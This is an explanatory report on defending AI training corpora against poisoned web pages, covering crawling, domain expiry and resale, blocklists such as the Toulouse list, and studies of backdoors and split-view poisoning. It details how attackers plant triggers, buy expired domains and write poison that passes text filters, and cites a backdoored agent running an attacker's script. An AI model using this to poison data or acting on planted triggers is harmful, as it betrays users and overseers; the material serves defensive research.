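# Domain Reputation, Blocklists and Provenance Checks Against Poisoned Web Pages in AI Training Data

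## How web pages reach training corpora and what an attacker can buy

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. Large language models are trained mostly on text that automated programs collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore publish pages meant to change how a future model behaves (poison documents) and wait for someone to train on them. The usual aim in the research literature is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular word or phrase (the trigger) appears in its input and then makes it do something the attacker chose.

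The people who assemble the training collection, called the corpus, can defend it by checking the text itself or where it came from. Checks on origin include blocklists of excluded sites, allowlists of the only sites admitted, rules about a domain's age, scores computed from links, and signed records of who published what. Domain reputation is any score or label that uses facts about a domain to predict whether its pages deserve trust. Every origin check lets some poisoned documents through (false negatives) and rejects some legitimate pages (false positives).

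### From a published page to a corpus

Suppose someone publishes a page at blog.example.org. The registered domain is example.org, the name the owner rents, and blog.example.org is a host, a server name under that domain. Before the page can enter most open corpora, Common Crawl must collect it. Common Crawl is a nonprofit, founded in 2007, that releases dated collections of web pages (crawl snapshots) about once a month. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three large open corpora.

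A crawler can fetch only addresses it already has, and it collects most of them from links on pages it fetched earlier. A new page therefore usually needs a link from elsewhere, and even then the crawler may skip it. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) describe how their employer, the Common Crawl Foundation, builds each month's fetch list. It takes the database left by the previous crawl, ranks it by how closely links connect a host to the rest of the web, and applies a budget to each host. A snapshot ends up with 2–3 billion URLs by their count, though Common Crawl's homepage gives a higher figure of 3–5 billion new pages a month. This is the earliest point at which a fact about the domain can keep a page out of the corpus, and no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. A poisoned page on an obscure host may be excluded at this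 stage without anyone having looked for it.

Software next extracts the main text from the HTML, stripping out menus and boilerplate regardless of the domain. Then the corpus builder compares the page's address with a URL blocklist, which takes little compute because the text doesn't have to be analysed. An allowlist or a rule about registration dates would fit at the same step, though a date rule needs registration records from outside the crawl. The remaining steps use only the text: rules about length, symbols and repetition, then a language detector, a quality classifier and deduplication. The builder can still drop a whole domain at any of these later steps if the URL has been kept with the text. Once a model has been trained on the corpus, removing a domain means training again.

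To measure how much poisoned text survives this sequence, Graf and colleagues took pages with reader comments from a late-2025 snapshot, simulated replacing the comments with poison, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 steps. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Of the pages that reached the filters, 28.8% passed the URL blocklists and text rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language rules, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Deduplication made no difference. In total, 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters passed all of them.

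Most of this loss had little to do with the poison, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments survived the same filters. An attacker who controls a whole page should do considerably better than 5.5%, because the filtering tools are public and he can test and rewrite the page until it passes.

### The life of a domain name

Registrars rent domain names to the public by the year, and a registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com. ICANN, a California nonprofit, sets the rules for .com and the other generic endings.

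Domain names are cheap and turn over quickly. Verisign (2026), the registry for .com, raised its wholesale price from $10.26 to $10.97 a year on 1 November 2026. A $0.20 ICANN fee brings a registrar's cost to $11.17 (*.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026*, 2026), and registrars add their own markup. Verisign processed 11.5 million new .com and .net registrations in the first quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, holders renewed 75.0% of the names due for renewal.

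What happens to a lapsed name depends on the registrar. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registrars to warn the holder roughly a month before expiry, roughly a week before, and again within five days after. The registrar may delete the registration at any time after expiry. An older ICANN working-group paper gives the registry's renewal grace period as 45 days, but a registrar can end it early by deleting the registration. Before deletion, the registrar must disconnect the name from its website for at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew. If it deletes the registration less than eight days after expiry, it must disconnect the name from expiry until deletion.

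Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period. The site stays offline, and the former holder can recover the name for a fee. One registrar charges $150, according to MainReg's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP)*. Five days of "pending delete" follow, during which nobody can recover the name. After that, the first person to request it can register it "as a new domain", according to DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference*. Competition for good names is stiff, and Exact Hosting's *Domain Redemption and Recovery Process* warns former holders about drop-catching services, which specialise in registering names on release. The periods from expiry to release add up to between 35 and about 80 days. Country endings such as .uk and .io may follow other timetables, according to DNSimple.

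When someone registers a deleted domain name again, it gets a new creation date. Under ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024), a registry records this date for every name. The domain will therefore look new to anyone who looks it up, however long the previous owner had it.

Many lapsed names never reach deletion because the registrar sells them first. Hostinger, a web host and registrar, runs a final closeout auction from day 37 to day 41 after expiry, a month before it would remove an unsold name from the customer's account. ICANN's recovery policy lets a registration agreement authorise the registrar to change the registration data at expiry, so that the existing registration passes to a new holder. The policy does not mention creation dates, but because the registration is never deleted, the buyer of a name registered in 2009 should get a record that still shows 2009. A rule against young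 domains would therefore block a name that was deleted and re-registered but accept one sold at auction, even if the same attacker bought both in the same week.

### What the attacker can hold

The cheapest purchase is a new domain that nobody has registered before. The attacker controls every page on it and can start the same day. But the domain has no history and no other site links to it, so getting a crawler to visit is the hard part, and checks on age or links can flag it.

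An expired domain comes with the previous owner's links and perhaps a good reputation, and an attacker can use it for two different attacks. One is split-view poisoning, in which a dataset's users receive different content from what its maker inspected. This is possible because some datasets, especially image collections, are distributed as lists of URLs with captions, and each user downloads the content separately. An attacker who takes over an expired domain on such a list can serve whatever he wants to everyone who downloads from it afterward, and the price of the domain does not depend on how many listed URLs it holds. He doesn't need a crawler to find his pages, and the maker's filters ran before he took over the domain.

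An attacker can also publish new pages on an expired domain and rely on the surviving links to bring the next crawl. The new text goes through the whole pipeline, including any check on the domain, but the links and perhaps the creation date are from before the attacker owned it. A domain that went through deletion was offline for at least 35 days, so a monthly crawler will probably have found it dead at least once. A dataset builder with access to older snapshots could look for that gap.

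Finally, an attacker can write on a site someone else owns, through a comment form, a wiki or a free blogging service, without buying a domain. The site's age, links and reputation are real, and a check on the domain can remove the attacker's text only by removing the site's legitimate pages too.

### How many poison documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of poison documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Until then, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, and mixed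 in 100, 250 or 500 poison documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also did runs with half or double the clean text. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poison document opened with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, continued with a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable the model's output is, and treated a rise above 50 as success. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

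People have since drawn broader conclusions from the figure of 250 than the experiment supports. Souly and colleagues did not put these models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test with a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A model of 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pointed out that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or to disable safety training. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether the documents would get past a crawler or a filter. Anthropic thought that attackers had always been limited mainly by the difficulty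 of getting any material included, and less by the number of examples. If that is right, domain checks address the main limit on attackers.

A harder target needs far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on FineWeb, turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line, and tried to make them download and run an attacker's script. When 0.1% of the tokens were poison, or about 500,000 documents, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts that mentioned a certain kind of file path. With 250 documents, all five runs scored 0.0%. With 2,500, a rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. The low-dose runs used a single seed and are noisy (50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500 in the same setup), so they do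 not locate a threshold, but they do show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack.

Their poison is also hard for text filters to catch. Much of it consisted of ordinary-looking changelogs and commit messages that stated matter-of-factly that a given path calls for a given command. This plain prose produced the 92.7%, while imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to spot, reached 3.2%.

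Some kinds of harm depend on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned documents. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that general damage to a model's language ability grows roughly as C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. A fixed batch of documents therefore does less damage as a corpus grows. A filter that removes nine tenths of the poison divides the damage by about 10^a, and the attacker has no threshold to aim for.

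Adding clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a fine-tuning study, 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make a model answer in German when it saw the name Michael had no effect on their own. With 100,000 clean examples added, the model did so 72.0% of the time. It is unknown whether pretraining behaves the same way, but the result is a reason to distrust any poisoning test that leaves out the clean data.

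### What a filter costs the attacker

Let n be the number of poison documents the attacker needs in the corpus, and suppose a filter judges each page separately and removes a poison document with probability r. If he publishes m pages, m(1 − r) of them survive on average. To end up with n he must publish

m = n/(1 − r).

With n = 250 and r = 0.9, that is 2,500 pages. Graf and colleagues write the same formula as n/p, where p is the chance that a page reaches the corpus. The formula gives an average, so an attacker who published exactly 2,500 pages would fall short about half the time; around 2,800 would give him a 97% chance of getting 250 through. Even a filter that catches nine poison documents in ten is therefore close to useless against this attacker, because he can put the extra pages on the domain he already rents and have a language model write them in an afternoon, at almost no extra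 cost.

The formula assumes that each page is accepted or rejected separately, but a blocklist or an age rule makes one decision for the whole domain. If the attacker puts every page on one domain and the check rejects it, publishing 2,500 pages instead of 250 doesn't help. He has to buy more domains. If each of k domains carries all 250 documents and the check rejects each domain independently with probability r, the chance that at least one domain survives is 1 − r^k.

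| Probability of removal (r) | Pages to publish if the filter judges each page separately | Domains to buy for a 90% chance if the check rejects whole domains | Registration cost of those domains at $11.17 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 4 | $45 |
| 0.9 | 2,500 | 22 | $246 |
| 0.99 | 25,000 | 230 | $2,569 |
| 0.999 | 250,000 | 2,302 | $25,713 |

Those costs are still modest but not negligible, and they rise if the crawler limits how many pages it takes from each site. If it fetched only 50 pages per domain, for example, an attacker facing r = 0.9 would need 50 domains on average to get the 250 documents into the corpus.

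This second calculation's weak assumption is that domains pass or fail independently, since many domain rules are deterministic. A rule that excludes every name registered in the past year rejects all 22 of the attacker's new domains, and would reject another thousand like them. It does nothing against an auctioned name with an old creation date or a comment on a newspaper's site. For such a rule, r is close to 1 for newly registered domains and close to 0 for the other two methods. An average across methods would mislead because the attacker will use one that works.

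False positives also have to be counted, and they can far outnumber the poisoned pages a filter removes. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of the legitimate pages in a snapshot of 2.5 billion loses 25 million of them to remove a few hundred poisoned documents. Domain rules can be even less selective. Excluding every .com and .net name registered in the first quarter of 2026 would have shut out 11.5 million names. Many of those sites will have had no writing worth keeping, but a corpus builder can't identify the ones that did from the registration date.

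## What published corpora check about a page's domain

Several of the large open corpora already apply domain rules, but mainly to keep out pornography. Most of the rules come from RefinedWeb, a corpus of five trillion tokens that Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) built entirely from Common Crawl pages and described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They wanted to show that well-filtered web text could train a model as good as one trained on hand-picked sources. Other teams then copied much of their pipeline, including the URL filtering.

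### The RefinedWeb recipe

The RefinedWeb team checked each page's URL before extracting any text, with the stated aim of filtering out fraudulent and adult websites. Its blocklist had about 4.6 million entries, of which 4,516,478 (99%) were adult sites and 42,445 were phishing or malware sites. The remaining 7,000 or so were dating, gambling, file hosting, chat and hate sites, and sites related to denial-of-service attacks.

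Adult content was judged by the page's address alone because classifiers and banned-word lists that run over the text tend to remove writing by minorities, as well as medical and legal pages.

Penedo and colleagues tested the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. Individual entries matched between one and 79,000 pages. The team inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than 100 that were listed by mistake, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. These sites were big and made up a significant part of what the list removed. The team took them off the list by hand.

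The list matched only 0.73% of pages, or about 18 million in a snapshot of 2.5 billion, so little would have been lost even if every match had been a mistake. The evidence that the list is accurate is much weaker, because the team inspected only sites with thousands of matching pages. A 30-page personal site listed by mistake would have stayed on the list. The team also didn't estimate how many fraudulent sites the list missed, which matters more for poisoning.

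A list can't include adult sites that nobody has reported, so the team added a score based on words in the URL. A "strict" word such as "groupsex" counts anywhere in the address, even inside a longer string, because some sites break up adult keywords to escape filters. A "hard" word such as "porn" counts only as a whole word. "Soft" words such as "sex" and "webcam" are suspicious only in combination. If s, h and w are the numbers of strict, hard and soft matches, the filter blocks the page when

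s ≥ 1 or h ≥ 1 or w ≥ 2.

The team chose the words by looking through the data, and kept short ambiguous strings off the strict list. "Ass", for example, would have blocked every address containing "massachusetts". The score would not flag an attacker's domain if it were named after gardening.

The URL filter also blocked a short list of high-quality sites, including Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub, Reddit and Stack Overflow. One purpose was to make the experiment more convincing by ruling out the objection that RefinedWeb was good only because it was full of Wikipedia. The other was to let later users add curated copies of those sites without creating duplicates. As a result, the filter rejects wikipedia.org and admits a domain registered yesterday, without assessing whether either site is trustworthy.

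### What later corpora kept

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues reused part of this setup to build FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They say the blocklist is meant to remove adult content and don't mention fraud. They trained more than 70 small models to compare design choices, but they added the blocklist together with the language, quality and repetition filters. They measured only the combined improvement from these filters, so the blocklist's share is unknown.

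According to *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), DCLM also adopted RefinedWeb's rule-based filters and added a quality classifier that looks only at the text. FLUX's own newer pipeline, published in March 2026, still starts with a domain list and URL word lists aimed at adult content. Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, takes its banned words and parts of words from both the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *101 Billion Arabic Words Dataset* (2024) used words alone, searching each URL for terms from a prepared file and then running a second check with a software library called rustrict.

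TxT360, a corpus from the LLM360 project, orders the steps differently. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model trained on it, places URL filtering after text extraction and language identification. The order affects how much computation the filtering takes more than it affects an attacker, whose page has to pass every step anyway. Like RefinedWeb, TxT360 also excludes good sites. Its makers collected 14 curated sources separately and, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025), excluded those sources' domains from the web portion to keep only one copy of each text.

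Among these corpora, a Japanese one filters domains most aggressively. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, found that harmful and irrelevant pages remained after quality filtering, and doubted that the usual blocklist covered Japanese sites well enough. They kept the list and added rules that block any host where more than 0.1% of pages contain the name of a dating site or more than 0.5% contain an expression from a hand-made list of harmful ones. They also removed Wikipedia, which they planned to add from another source, and the forum 5ch.net.

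These thresholds are very low. A single page that names a dating site is enough to remove a whole host with fewer than 1,000 pages, and a single page with a listed expression is enough to remove one with fewer than 200. In principle, a spammer could get a small blog excluded by leaving one comment, provided that text extraction keeps the comment. The team preferred recall (catching as much harmful material as possible) to precision (catching only harmful material), and acknowledged that this put many harmless websites on their list.

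Host filtering cut the corpus from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million. It removed 6.7% of the pages but 11.5% of the characters, because the removed pages averaged about 3,260 characters and the remaining ones 1,800. Some of the removed text came from Wikipedia and 5ch, and the published totals don't separate those sites from the harmless ones that the rules removed by accident.

The removal rates from four corpora give a sense of scale:

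| Corpus | When the check runs | What it matches | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Before text extraction | About 4.6 million listed domains | 0.73% of 832 million test pages, before corrections |
| Japanese corpus | After quality filtering and deduplication | Listed domains, two rules about a host's pages, Wikipedia, 5ch.net | 6.7% of pages |
| Dolma 3 | After text extraction | Words and parts of words in the URL | 0.9% of the pool (2.3 billion documents) |
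| FLUX | Before language identification | Listed domains | 0.26% of the input |

Text rules remove far more than domain checks do. When Gowtham and colleagues added a standard set of text rules to URL and language filtering, the number of remaining tokens fell by 44.8%. For most corpora, then, the domain check is a first pass that takes little compute and removes very little.

### The Toulouse list

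The domain list that RefinedWeb, FLUX and the Japanese team used is usually called UT1, after Université Toulouse 1 Capitole, the French university it comes from. It is a collection of lists by theme, used mainly by schools to control what pupils can open. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the multilingual corpus OSCAR 22.01, reports that Fabrice Prigent, who maintains the list, updates it two or three times a week. People and automated programs contribute entries, which they find through existing indexes, search engines and the sites already on the list.

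In notes accompanying a January 2020 version, Prigent thanked more than a dozen outside contributors to the adult list and asked anyone who found a mistake to email him. He took the phishing entries from SURBL, a service that tracks domains appearing in spam. Corpus builders who use the phishing category therefore get a security feed secondhand, with any delay in the feed added to the delay before they download a copy.

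The adult list has grown from about 2 million domains in 2020 to 3.7 million records in 2022 and 4.64 million in October 2024. The last figure comes from a mirror of Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017). The phishing list grew faster, from 42,445 entries in RefinedWeb's copy to 135,598. The maintainer of a repackaged copy of the lists (Université Toulouse 1 Capitole, 2018) was still updating it in January 2026.

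A corpus builder also has to choose among the categories, because many of them have nothing to do with harm. The October 2024 version includes 4,574 press sites, 1,485 blogs, 1,896 online banks and a list of educational sites for French libraries. A school might have reasons to block newspapers during an exam, but a language model's training data would be worse without them. Another category lists 20 sex-education sites that other filters might mistake for pornography. Careful builders don't block the whole archive, which would remove a lot of good text. The RefinedWeb team, for example, picked ten categories.

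### New and expired domains on a blocklist

This kind of list can block a domain only if a person or a program had found and categorized it by the date of the copy that the corpus builder uses. An attacker who registers a new domain after that date will always pass the check, however crude his pages are.

An attacker who registers the domain before L will probably pass too. A blocklist would include the site only if someone noticed it and it fit a category. A website full of ordinary-looking changelogs, like the poison that Hu and colleagues used, contains no pornography and steals no passwords. There is no category for pages that try to influence language models, and a visitor would have no reason to report the site. The phishing feed gives some protection if the attacker also uses the domain for ordinary fraud, but he can buy a separate domain for that for about $11. Researchers have also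 directly measured a delay before security blocklists pick up malicious domains.

A builder can catch more bad domains by applying a recent copy of the list to older snapshots. If someone reports a domain in 2026, the builder can remove its pages from a 2024 crawl. But the copy may be older than the corpus. The Lucie Training Dataset, a multilingual corpus released in 2025, takes some of its text from an earlier corpus called RedPajama, whose makers had tagged URLs that appeared on the Toulouse list. According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the Lucie team filtered by those existing tags. Any domain added to the list after that tagging would have passed the filter. Teams that reuse another corpus's word lists have a similar problem, although pornographic vocabulary changes more slowly than the set of phishing domains.

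Whether the filter blocks an expired domain depends on what the previous owner did with it. If the site once hosted pornography and its entry is still on the list, the filter will block the new owner's pages too, whether or not the new owner is an attacker. If the site was a cooking blog or a local newspaper, the filter will let them through. Since the lists are free to download, an attacker can look up a domain before buying it. The list therefore excludes some expired domains that an attacker might otherwise have bought, but leaves plenty of others.

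The Toulouse collection has a category called "reaffected", described only as websites "which have been reaffected". The word may be a literal translation of the French for "reassigned", in which case it would refer to domains that have changed owners. The category had eight entries in October 2024. Even if that reading is right, eight entries are too few to be useful as a check on ownership when people register more than 11 million new .com and .net names in a quarter.

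### Checks on age and ownership

None of these pipeline descriptions mentions a registration date, a change of owner or how long a site has been online. Papers leave out details, so someone may have tried such a test without reporting it. But Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, reviewed the signals that production pipelines use and likewise concluded that the quality filters look only at a page's text, apart from blocklists by category and corpora that start from links on social media. He works at the Common Crawl Foundation, so he was well placed to know of a newer approach.

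The filter that comes closest to checking how someone runs a site was prompted by copyright law. The Lucie team wanted to respect European rules that let publishers opt out of data mining, so it removed every URL from sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler in July 2024 through robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may fetch. It also removed every site that had no such file.

This second rule has an accidental security benefit. A site that had gone offline by July 2024 couldn't serve a robots.txt file, so its older pages presumably disappeared from the corpus too. An attacker who let his domain lapse after the crawl would have lost his poisoned documents, but harmless blogs that had shut down would have lost their pages as well. The rule is a poor test of good faith, though it was never meant as one, because an attacker who is still paying for the domain can add the file in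 a minute, and plenty of harmless small sites never had one.

Commercial laboratories disclose much less. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues write that companies often treat data curation as a trade secret, and that even the open-weight models Llama 3 and Mixtral were released without their training data. Technical reports occasionally mention a filter. DeepMind filtered Gopher's web pages with Google's SafeSearch, which removes explicit content, and then with rules about the text. OpenAI built GPT-3's web data by running a text classifier over Common Crawl. None of these filters checks who owns a domain or how long they have owned it.

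OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Without buying any registration data, they could record when they first saw a domain and when its content suddenly changed. They would have reason to keep this secret, since an attacker who knew the rule could wait until it no longer applied. The public record therefore supports a firm conclusion about the open corpora but almost none about the closed ones.

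### Letting people choose the pages

The checks described so far admit a page unless there is a reason to exclude it. A corpus builder can instead admit only pages that someone has recommended. OpenAI did this in 2019 for WebText, the training data of GPT-2. It took pages linked from Reddit posts with a score ("karma") of at least 3 and left out Wikipedia. OpenWebText is an outside team's public reconstruction of WebText.

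Requiring a link from a Reddit post with at least 3 points would stop an attacker who only registers a domain, publishes some pages and waits. But a post starts with one point from its own author, so two friends or two spare accounts can bring it to 3. The rule also doesn't check how old the domain is. Because it applies to each page separately, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus needs links to 250 pages. Posting them is tedious and gives Reddit's moderators many chances to notice a pattern, but it costs very little money.

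The rule is also vulnerable to split-view poisoning, because the corpus builder may fetch a page years after Reddit users voted for the link. An attacker could search old Reddit posts for popular links to domains that are now for sale, and would need no new votes.

WebText held about eight million documents, while a single Common Crawl snapshot now has 2–3 billion URLs, so a corpus of WebText's size leaves out more than 99% of one month's crawl. The share of good writing lost is smaller, since much of a crawl is spam, duplicates and shop listings. But this method still excludes any good page that Reddit's users never came across or didn't care for.

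Later teams wanted more text, so they used the recommended pages to train classifiers. GPT-3's filter was trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, then used to find similar pages in Common Crawl. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, used a similar filter trained on pages linked from well-scored Reddit posts. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on ELI5, a collection of long answers from a Reddit forum. These methods recover a great deal of text but no longer check its origin, so a page on a new domain can pass without a recommendation if it reads like the recommended pages.

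Choosing whole sites by hand is stricter. For part of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, the builders took pages only from a list of sites they had chosen, a method they called pseudo-crawling. Okazaki and colleagues counted 539 domains on the list. Ostendorff analysed more than 5.6 million hosts in one 2024 snapshot, so a list of that length covers roughly one site in ten thousand. The ROOTS builders evidently found this too little, because they also included text from OSCAR, which comes from the general crawl. An attacker who couldn't get onto the list could still have reached the corpus through OSCAR.

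The Common Pile, released in 2025, takes public-domain and openly licensed text from about 30 chosen sources. Its makers were concerned with copyright, but the licensing rule also excludes most of the web, including nearly everything published under ordinary copyright.

One advantage of a short list over a score or a classifier is that a person can monitor it. The list excludes new domains automatically because nobody has added them. Expired domains are a danger only if a listed site's registration lapses, and one person could check all 539 registrations in a day or two and repeat the check before each download. Nobody could do that by hand for 5.6 million hosts. The list doesn't protect against text that strangers post on approved sites, and a large site with open comments may give an attacker more opportunity than a small domain of his own.

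## The expired-domain purchase experiment and the hash check

Expired domains are a much bigger problem for large image datasets than for a short list of approved sites. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could take over by registering expired domains. They posted the study in February 2023 and revised it for a 2024 security conference, so several figures exist in two versions.

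LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user has to download them from the original sites. This makes split-view poisoning possible. An attacker can replace an image but not its caption, because the caption is in the list.

### Expired and for sale

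The team looked up every domain name in the ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from data centres in two regions. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the reply for a name that has no record in the domain name system. Requiring four failures excluded sites with a brief fault. It also excluded lapsed domains that someone else had already registered, since these normally have a record again.

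The team counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it in August 2022. They excluded names that squatters were reselling, because those purchases tend to be slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and selected from the top until a hypothetical budget ran out. They asked for prices on only 10,000 domains per dataset, so the shares in the last two columns below are lower bounds.

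| Dataset (release year) | Images listed | On expired domains, 2022 | Buyable for $1,000, July 2023 prices | Buyable for $10,000, August 2022 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
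| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 0.79% |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 0.48% |

The $10,000 column comes from the first version of the study and the $1,000 column from the revision. The revised text still gives the share that $1,000 buys as 0.02% to 0.79%, but the revised table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The range in the text exactly matches the old $10,000 column, so it is almost certainly left over from the first version.

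The study's best-known figure is that $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M at July 2023 prices. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. At $12 each, $60 would have bought five domains, which would have had to host an average of about 8,000 LAION-400M images each. Few lapsed domains host that many, so an attacker who kept buying would soon have to settle for domains with fewer images. In LAION-400M, spending $1,000 would have given an attacker control of only about five times as many images as spending $60.

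Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even a new one has some. Kakao Brain released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and the team checked it the same day. According to the revised figures, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of the earliest domains had expired before its release.

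The revision added MMC4, OBELISC and RefinedWeb, three datasets from 2023. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their entries were on expired domains. RefinedWeb's text comes with the dataset, so its 276 million entries are presumably the image links that accompany the text.

### Who was downloading

These numbers matter mainly if people are still downloading the images. To test whether they are, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random from those for sale. They ran a server on the domains for twelve months from August 2022.

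The server answered every image request with "404 Not Found", so download programs skipped the image as they would have if the domain were still dead. Carlini's talk slides, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, condense the server to a few lines of code, with a variable named "does_nicholas_feel_evil_today" set to False. Changing it to True would have made the server send a poisoned picture instead.

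About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from people and crawlers with no interest in the datasets. The team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset if it met two conditions within some period:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six domains.
- At least half of its requests to those domains were for URLs in the dataset.

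The first condition excludes visitors who want only a few images, and the second excludes crawlers that collect everything on a site. For Conceptual Captions, the team received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 addresses. Only 64 addresses met both conditions, but they made 28,000 of the requests.

By this measure, people downloaded Conceptual Captions at least 29 times a month, Conceptual 12M at least 33 times and LAION-400M at least 10 times. The three LAION billion-image lists had between two and seven downloads each. Across all ten datasets, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in the first six months.

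Two other facts suggest that these were dataset downloads. Many visitors requested the images in the order of the dataset's list, which is random, so a visitor without the list could not have guessed it. And 77% of the traffic carried the identifying text built into img2dataset, a popular free program for downloading image datasets.

The count probably misses some of the largest users, because it treats each internet address as a separate downloader. The *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes downloading LAION-5B as a seven-day job for ten machines. If ten machines with separate addresses each fetched a tenth of the list, none would reach 90%. The team instead attributed the low counts to people rarely downloading the billion-image lists whole and using smaller selections from them.

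### The search for real attacks

Since the attack had been possible for years, the team also looked for signs that someone had used it. They searched for domains whose images had changed since the dataset's release and whose registration records showed a new owner.

The researchers had the original images for Conceptual Captions and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. When they compared the images by appearance, only one domain matched the pattern. A squatter had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image. An exact file comparison flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the domain records lapse for a while and had re-encoded the images.

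For LAION-400M, the team compared the November 2021 release with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This search could easily have missed a small attack, since it covered roughly one in a thousand of the domains with changed images. It also ended in August 2022, six months before the study made the method widely known.

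Attackers may not have found the attack worthwhile. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University quoted by Fast Company Middle East, doubted that it had many practical uses. He thought the work of finding the URLs, buying the domains and preparing the material would probably outweigh the benefit.

Finding expired domains, at least, takes little work. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets* describes an informal partial repeat from October 2023, which used a free code library and a standard lookup command to check the first 10,000 of the 112,843 domains in Conceptual Captions. It lists eleven expired domains with images whose captions mention birds, priced from $9.20 to $25 each, or about $171 in total.

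That exercise didn't produce a new share for the whole dataset, so the 2022 lookups remain the better guide, and the shares in 2026 are uncertain. More domains on the old lists will have lapsed since 2022, but a domain also drops out of the expired count when someone registers it, even if the buyer is an attacker.

### Training on replaced images

To test whether so few images could affect a model, the team trained a version of CLIP on LAION-400M with some images replaced. CLIP learns to score how well an image and a caption match, and people use it to label pictures and to filter the output of image generators.

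The attacker can't edit captions, so he has to find ones that already contain the word he wants. To make the model mistake one picture for an apple, for example, the team found 1,000 captions containing "apple" whose images were on domains they could buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with the chosen picture. They did this for ten kinds of object, with a limit of $1,000 for all the domains. The attack succeeded for 60% of the targets.

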